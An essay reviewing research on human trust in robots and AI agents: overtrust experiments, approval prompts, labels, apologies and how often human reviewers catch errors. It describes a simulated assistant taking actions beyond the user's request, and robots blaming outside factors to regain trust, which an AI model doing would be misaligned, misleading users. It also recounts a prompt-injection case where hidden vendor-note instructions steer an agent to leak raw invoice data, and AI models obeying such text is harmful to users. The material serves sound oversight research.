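Pollsters have probably collected very little data on multi-agent systems, because few people have heard of them. They could explain the idea first, as the AAA Foundation does when it shows respondents a video about levels of vehicle automation, but the explanation might largely determine the answers. For example, a pollster could describe the agents that run a warehouse as "several AI programs that check one another's work", which sounds reassuring, or as "several AI programs that make decisions without a person", which sounds alarming.

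## Experiments on trust: what changes people's reliance

Many people say in surveys that they distrust driverless cars, but their answers don't show what would change how they behave around one. Experimenters can test this by giving some people an explanation, a label or an apology and comparing their behavior with that of people who received nothing. The best outcome is for people's trust to match the system's reliability more closely, which sometimes means trusting it less.

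### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers measure trust through questionnaires, such as by asking people how reliable a robot seems, or by observing behaviour, such as whether people follow the robot's directions, override its decisions or check its work. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) reviews 21 experiments, of which nine used only questionnaires, three only behaviour and nine both.

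How much people say they trust a robot can differ from how they act around it. A packer may consider a robot unreliable but still walk in front of it because she is in a hurry. People also behave differently when they know they are in a study. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes an experiment in which participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part.

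To measure calibration, researchers also have to know when the system is right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) separate three aspects of supervising an AI agent: how carefully people think they checked its work, what they did to check it, and whether they fixed the error. Someone can feel they checked carefully, and actually do thorough checks, but still miss the error.

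### What makes people trust robots

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that a robot's performance and attributes mattered most. A 2021 update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, confirmed that the person, the robot and the setting all affect trust. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, lists the update's figures:

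| Factor | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as reliability | 0.60 |
| Robot's attributes, such as human-like features and transparency | 0.45 |
| Person's ability | 0.27 |
| Person's characteristics, such as a general tendency to trust | 0.22 |
| Team | 0.27 |
| Task | 0.17 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a factor accounts for in a simple statistical model, which is 36% for performance and about 3% for the task. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Kalluri gives two different totals for the number of studies behind them (142 and 69), but the ranking agrees with the 2011 result.

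McKenna and colleagues' meta-analysis is more recent, but it covers only experiments published up to June 2020, before language models began to direct robots. Experimenters' changes to their robots raised trust by 0.33 standard deviations on average, so the average person who met a changed robot trusted it more than about 63% of the comparison group did. Results varied widely, and a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a slight fall in trust to a large rise.

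McKenna and colleagues also sorted the experiments by what put the user at risk. The effect was 0.49 when people relied on a robot without knowing how competent it was, and 0.13 when a large, heavy robot worked near them. Only the first effect was statistically significant, so they advise developers to concentrate on performance.

That advice is sensible, but their analysis gives it little support. The categories did not differ significantly, and many experiments in the first category varied the robot's voice, gaze or comments instead of its performance. The 2021 correlation is better evidence that reliability matters. The figure for heavy robots comes from only three results, so it is weak evidence about what would make packers trust a warehouse robot.

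Appearance is more troubling because it can raise trust without making a robot safer. *Talking body* cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants, in which human-like features had a medium positive effect on perceived trust. The evidence on AI systems in general is mixed. Several experiments in the review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found that human-like features had no effect, or had one only under certain conditions. In the experiments reported in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, politeness did not offset the effect of mistakes on people's trust ratings.

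### Following a faulty robot

The best-known experiment on trusting a robot too much is Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Each participant first interacted with a robot in an ordinary guidance task, and half saw it navigate badly. Minutes later, the researchers simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms, and the participant had to decide whether to follow the robot. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had just seen it fail.

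The robot's past performance, the strongest factor in the 2021 meta-analysis, apparently made no difference to whether people followed it, but only about 13 people had seen it fail. Even if all 13 followed it, the true rate among such people could be as low as about 80%. Participants may also have assumed that the researchers would not put them in danger. If so, people would follow a faulty robot less readily in a real fire than they did in the experiment. People also defer in this way outside laboratories. A packer, for example, may assume that her employer would not use an unsafe robot.

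In a later study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a robot advised participants as they identified threats and made simulated decisions about whether to kill. A physical robot and a virtual one influenced them equally, and both had more influence on participants who thought the robot was intelligent. People might therefore defer to a software agent in much the same way.

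### Explanations

AI agents often show users a record of their steps so that people can find mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested such records on an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, people using the standard record missed small but important errors. For example, 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer.

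The team then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The display therefore raised trust without clearly improving calibration. However, the study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

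Explaining an action's consequences may work better than describing the agent's process. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

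Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four approval prompts. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 |
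| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 |

The gap between the two approval columns shows how well people told safe requests from unsafe ones, since someone who approved everything would score 100% in both. The gap grew from 37 to 62 percentage points, which is an improvement in calibration, but most of it came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. The fuller prompts also took about twice as long and felt more demanding.

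Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. In a separate test without human reviewers, the software that gathers the evidence blocked suspicious actions itself. For one agent, this cut the share of test cases in which an unsafe action went ahead from 43.3% to 5.0%, while slightly hindering legitimate work.

### Stated uncertainty

A system that reports its uncertainty could direct people's attention where it is needed. For example, a robot with a poor view of an aisle might prompt a packer to look down it. To show that such reports improve the calibration of people's reliance, an experiment would have to find that people check more when the robot reports low confidence, and no less than they should when it reports high confidence.

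Kalluri cites research in which robots that displayed social cues and acknowledged uncertainty received higher trust ratings than robots that worked equally well but did neither. This shows only that trust rose, and the rise could have come from the social cues rather than the acknowledgment of uncertainty.

A system may also be confidently wrong. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a language model that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated rules that banned one kind of action, the model's errors let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped. Referring low-confidence cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised the share of harmless tools held up from 4% to 7%. Most of the dangerous errors remained because the model had not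 marked them as low-confidence.

### Labels and certificates

Evidence that certification labels increase public trust is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews studies of labels, including one from 2024 that found AI certification labels had no effect. It also describes a proposed tipping point, below which a label can raise trust and above which it adds nothing. If that is right, labels most influence trust in the systems that seem least trustworthy, so it is very important that the certificates are accurate.

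People may also trust a label without learning much about the system. A safety label on Digit that didn't mention the barriers, for example, could encourage somebody to stand next to the robot. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about AI labels. One interviewee distinguished trusting AI in general from trusting what a label indicates about a model's performance. Others worried that technical measurements would overwhelm ordinary users or fail to interest them.

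In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them, and some saw a warning about the flattery. The warning lowered their reported trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and in its performance by 0.11, but had limited effect on how far its advice influenced them.

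A label that only disclosed that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that disclosure alone will make people more careful. IMDA's advice to tell customers they are dealing with an agent may still be right, because people are entitled to know.

### Apologies and repairs

After an error, a robot can apologise, explain what happened, promise to do better or try to fix the problem. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations helped restore trust, especially when they were specific or came with an apology. People also reported more trust in a robot that tried to repair its mistake than in one that did nothing, even if the repair was imperfect.

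These repairs have limits. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apology only partly restored people's belief in its reliability, and the effect varied with age and task. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as errors accumulate, and that a broken promise leaves trust lower than a simpler repair would have. Kalluri describes a set of experiments in which none of the usual strategies fully restored perceived trustworthiness after three violations.

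The timing of a robot's attempt to repair trust may also matter. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a simulated evacuation in which fewer people followed a robot if it made the attempt after a violation than if it did so during one.

Researchers disagree about whether a robot should accept the blame for a failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes experiments in which apologies that accepted responsibility restored more trust than denials did. But *When Robots Say No* cites a navigation experiment in which the robot regained the most trust by blaming outside factors. Neither result shows whether the robot deserved that trust. If blaming a wet floor restores the most trust, a manufacturer has a reason to program the robot to do so even when its brakes failed.

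An apology therefore helps people calibrate their trust only if it gives them accurate information, for instance that engineers have fixed the fault or that the robot still brakes badly in the loading bay. Apologies become less effective after repeated errors, which is partly reassuring because it suggests that people eventually respond to a robot's record.

### How often people catch errors

Human approval works as a safeguard only if people notice bad requests. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers using its programming agent (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time.

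Workload seems to make this worse. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar problems among 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files.

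Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands. It let 116 through, and the human testers had caught only six of those, so using both safeguards would have raised the share stopped only to 89.6%. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the automatic check its default. It does not report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the same test. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects.

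*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic work than when online participants judged matters in which they had no stake. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that rate is hard to interpret because most commands are probably safe. IMDA advises monitoring how often reviewers reject requests, which is hard to interpret for the same reason. A company could resolve this by planting a command, as Anthropic did.

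Real users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they don't approve everything automatically. A company might get more careful decisions by asking people about a few meaningful choices than about every command.

### Feeling in control

Dissanayake and colleagues found that people can miss errors while feeling sure of their work. Thirty-six participants used an agent to write short programs, some with a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. When they left one in place, 79% of their confidence ratings were still 4 or 5 out of 5.

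The time people spent on a task was a better sign of careful checking than their confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. After seeing the results of their earlier work, they fixed more defects in the second round (51%) than in the first (28%), which may be due to feedback, practice or both. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups were small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

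More choice did not solve the problem in Yan's experiment either. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve each action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. Those who saw only the actions that an automatic review flagged blocked 54%. People who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 40%, but felt about as much in control as the others.

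Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Some approvals were reasonable, since many people would welcome a call to the airport to confirm a flight. It is harder to explain why 17 of 23 people let the assistant read private messages. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the group that wrote rules, so assignment to the groups was not fully random.

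Effort and expertise also affect how people rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the public with cadets at West Point, the American military academy. Members of the public switched to incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets did so in 3.9%. Although the cadets were less likely to trust AI too much, they were not correspondingly better at accepting correct advice.

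These experiments concern software and simulated decisions, and people have less time to decide when they are dealing with robots. In Hossain and colleagues' study, a typical decision with the best prompt took 33 seconds. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 33 metres in that time.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising agents also wears down the skills that supervision requires. It discusses measuring how well oversight is working as one remedy. Another may be to send people fewer bad requests. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison in which the way people supervised an agent had more effect on how many problematic actions they encountered than on their ability to correct them.

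### Should guidelines seek trust?

Some researchers treat public acceptance as a legitimate goal. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* argues that people are unlikely to use a robot they consider untrustworthy. McKenna and colleagues add that workers who trust robots will be more willing to share a workspace with them. Distrust can also cause harm, for example if a frail person refuses help from a safe care robot and falls getting out of bed. Another argument for acceptance is democratic, that people who have to live alongside robots should have some influence over where companies use them.

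Others want guidelines to aim for trustworthiness and to help people distrust systems that do not deserve their trust. *Evolving Trust in Robots* aims to promote "appropriate levels of trust". After the evacuation experiment, Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, suggested that the more important question might be how to stop people from trusting rescue robots too much, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute.

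Safety and public acceptance often call for the same measures, since reliability is strongly associated with trust. The two goals conflict when a company can win acceptance without making its system safer, for example with a human-like face or an apology. These may cost less than better brakes, so a guideline that measures success by acceptance could encourage companies to invest in them instead of safety. Under such a guideline, a warning that kept packers out of a dangerous loading bay would also count as a failure if it made them trust the robots less.

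People may eventually learn from experience which systems make frequent errors, but not which ones make rare and serious errors. Cruise estimated that a fault in its cars could cause a crash with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, far more than any passenger will ever travel. People have to rely on outside evidence to judge dangers like that, and their own good experience could mislead them.

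It is therefore reasonable to consider acceptance when deciding whether to deploy a robot, but acceptance is not evidence that the robot is safe. A guideline could recommend that a warehouse record how often packers stop a robot that is about to make a mistake and how often they stop one that is working properly. If a new safety label reduced both numbers, it would have made the packers trust the robot more without making them better at judging when to stop it.
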